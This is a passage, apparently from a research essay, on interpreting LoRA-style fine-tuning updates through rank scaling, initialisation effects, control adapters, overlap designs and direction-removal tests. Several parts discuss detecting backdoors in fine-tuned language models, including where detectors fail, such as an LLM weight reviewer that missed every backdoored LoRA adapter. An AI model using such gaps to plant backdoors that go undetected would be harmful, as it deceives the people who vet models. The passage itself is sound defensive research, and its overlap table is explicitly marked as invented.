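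In the rank experiment, Lelle kept α at 16, so s was 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. With the statistic computed from BA, a threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, although half of each group was clean. With the statistic computed from sBA instead, the same threshold flags all six at rank 8 and none at rank 32. Including s gives the updates their true sizes, but the detector still needs a different threshold for each rank.

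A random subspace is too low a baseline for judging how much of an update lies in the starting input directions of a method such as PiSSA. Suppose the gradient for a square matrix consists of independent random numbers, so it favours no direction. The first-order formula for PiSSA's update has two terms of equal expected size, one of which lies entirely within the starting input directions. About half of the first update's squared norm will therefore fall in those directions, whereas a random subspace would capture only 1.6% at rank 64 in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Since the initialisation produces a share of about one half by default, that share alone is not evidence that the task uses the principal components.

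With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC of Lelle's statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The seed now affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Among adapters with the same seed, backdoored or not, the statistic differed by at most 0.0000027, while changing only the seed could shift it by 0.0000064. Lelle attributes this variation to the initialisation, but the seed also set the order of the training data, so the runs can't separate the two effects. When PiSSA uses an exact SVD, its initialisation is the same for every seed, so differences between repeated runs come only from other sources of randomness.

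Training a control adapter on shuffled labels keeps the inputs, the answers and the number of steps the same but breaks the link between each input and its answer. The model may memorise the shuffled pairs, which also changes the weights, so a second control trained on unrelated data is useful.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent backdoor detections were spurious. In one, a method ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens in the vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise, which isn't enough to show that the phrase activates a hidden behaviour.

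Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used clean fine-tunes as a reference in a similar way. A script summarised each weight change as a page of affected words, and a language model reviewed the page. In one backdoored model, the row that revealed the hidden rule scored 9.9. The highest-scoring rows of the clean fine-tunes ranged from 5.8 to 14.2, so the score alone couldn't identify the backdoor, and the reviewer had to consider which word the row contained. The reference models were trained with the same recipe as the tested models, and Bulut didn't try references trained with a different one. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

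AdaLoRA gave more rank to feed-forward matrices and top layers on every task, so only departures from that pattern can be evidence about a particular task. For example, an attention matrix might keep an unusually high rank on one task but not on others. If this happens at several rank budgets, and with both sensitivity and magnitude as the importance score, the task is a more plausible cause than the settings.

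### Two tasks, two starts

A two-by-two design can estimate how much of an update's direction comes from the method and how much from the task. Suppose we fine-tune one base model on maths and on summarisation, initialising with PiSSA and with MiLoRA for each task. All four adapters have the same rank, and we tune the learning rate separately for each initialisation. We repeat every run with a second seed, then compare the top 16 output directions of the net updates to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

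The overlaps in this table are invented, to show two patterns that the experiment could produce:

| Pair of adapters | Invented overlap, pattern 1 | Invented overlap, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same start, different seeds | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different tasks, same start | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Same task, different starts | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Different tasks, different starts | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Pattern 1 seems to come from the method, because changing the task lowers the overlap only from 0.70 to 0.62, while changing the initialisation lowers it to 0.11. Pattern 2 seems to come from the task, because the overlap stays at 0.58 when the initialisation changes but falls to 0.12 when the task changes.

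The last row is the right baseline for both patterns. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.004, but adapters with different tasks and initialisations overlap about 20 times as much. They share a base model and perhaps a text format, and either could produce common directions.

Averaging across initialisations can hide differences between them. For pairs of adapters trained on different tasks from the same initialisation, an average of 0.62 could come from 0.90 for the PiSSA pair and 0.34 for the MiLoRA pair. PiSSA's updates strongly favoured the principal directions in the LLaMA2-7B measurements, so the two pairs need separate results. Input and output directions also need separate tables because the initialisation can affect them differently.

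When a comparison of initialisations includes ordinary LoRA, the choice of seeds determines what it measures. Runs with the same seed start from the same random A₀, which was enough to make the trained A matrices similar across tasks in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Using different seeds makes it possible to separate the method's effect from that of a particular A₀.

One published result resembles pattern 2. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) analysed fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It translated the singular vectors of each weight change into words and had a language model judge whether they were relevant to the training data. For every dataset and adaptation method tested, the language model judged most of them relevant. After training on photographs of flowers, for example, the top vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". This analysis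 tested what the vectors mean, not whether those from different methods overlap, since two methods could learn different directions that both relate to flowers.

### Removing a direction from the update

Neither a spectrum nor an overlap shows whether the model uses a direction, but we can test this by removing the direction from the net update and measuring the model's behaviour again. If the SVD of the update contains the term σuvᵀ, subtracting that term removes one input–output connection and leaves the base weight unchanged.

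The test also works for directions that aren't singular vectors of the update. For any output direction u of length 1,

(I − uuᵀ)ΔW

is the update without anything it writes along u. Applying this to each of PiSSA's starting output directions would show whether the trained model's new ability depends on them.

Removing a strong direction also makes the update smaller, which could weaken the behaviour by itself. For example, an update with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of 5. Removing the largest term reduces the norm to 3, and so does multiplying the whole update by 0.6. If the behaviour disappears when the term is removed but not when the update is scaled, the lost direction is a better explanation than the lost size. Testing unrelated abilities as well would show whether the removal damaged the model more generally.

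Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the top singular vectors of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. In one backdoored model, a single output direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a test limited to the first few could have missed it. When an input looks anomalous along such a direction, their method removes that direction from the layer's activations. This also removes the base model's own contribution along that direction, so it is a less specific test than removing the direction from the update.

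*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) tested larger parts of the update in two language models that had been fully fine-tuned for medicine. Adding all the changes in the text-processing layers to the original models reproduced 97% and 118% of the gain on medical questions. The feed-forward changes reproduced more of the gain than any other broad group of matrices. But in one model they made up 88% of the update's squared norm, and random selections of changes matched for size sometimes reproduced as much of the gain or more. Removing the feed-forward or attention changes from the finished models didn't isolate the medical ability either. Without the random controls, the feed-forward result could have been mistaken for evidence that the new medical knowledge was in those matrices.

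The closest example for LoRA is the experiment in which Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank intruder dimensions. They changed the merged weight rather than the net update, so they also shrank any part of the base weight along those directions.

The same kind of test can show what evidence a detector relies on. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the hidden rule, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows instead.

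A removal test can't show where a direction came from. A PiSSA adapter might depend on a principal direction only because it was initialised there, while an adapter initialised differently might learn the same behaviour in other directions. If the removal has no effect, other directions or layers may have compensated.

### With only the adapter file

An analyst can calculate the scaled product sBA, its singular values and its effective rank from the adapter's factors and settings file. For an unconverted PiSSA, MiLoRA or OLoRA adapter, the analyst also needs the base weight, which is often public, to calculate the net update and see which directions the initialisation favours. Reconstructing ordinary LoRA's random A₀ is harder because it requires the original seed and code.

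Repeating seeds, training controls, varying AdaLoRA's settings and running the two-by-two design all require new training runs. An analyst who has to guess the training recipe can still train approximate controls, but any difference between these controls and the downloaded adapter could come from a wrong guess.

A removal test requires the base model but no training data or further training, so it is often the strongest check available for a downloaded adapter. It works only for behaviour the analyst can already produce and measure.
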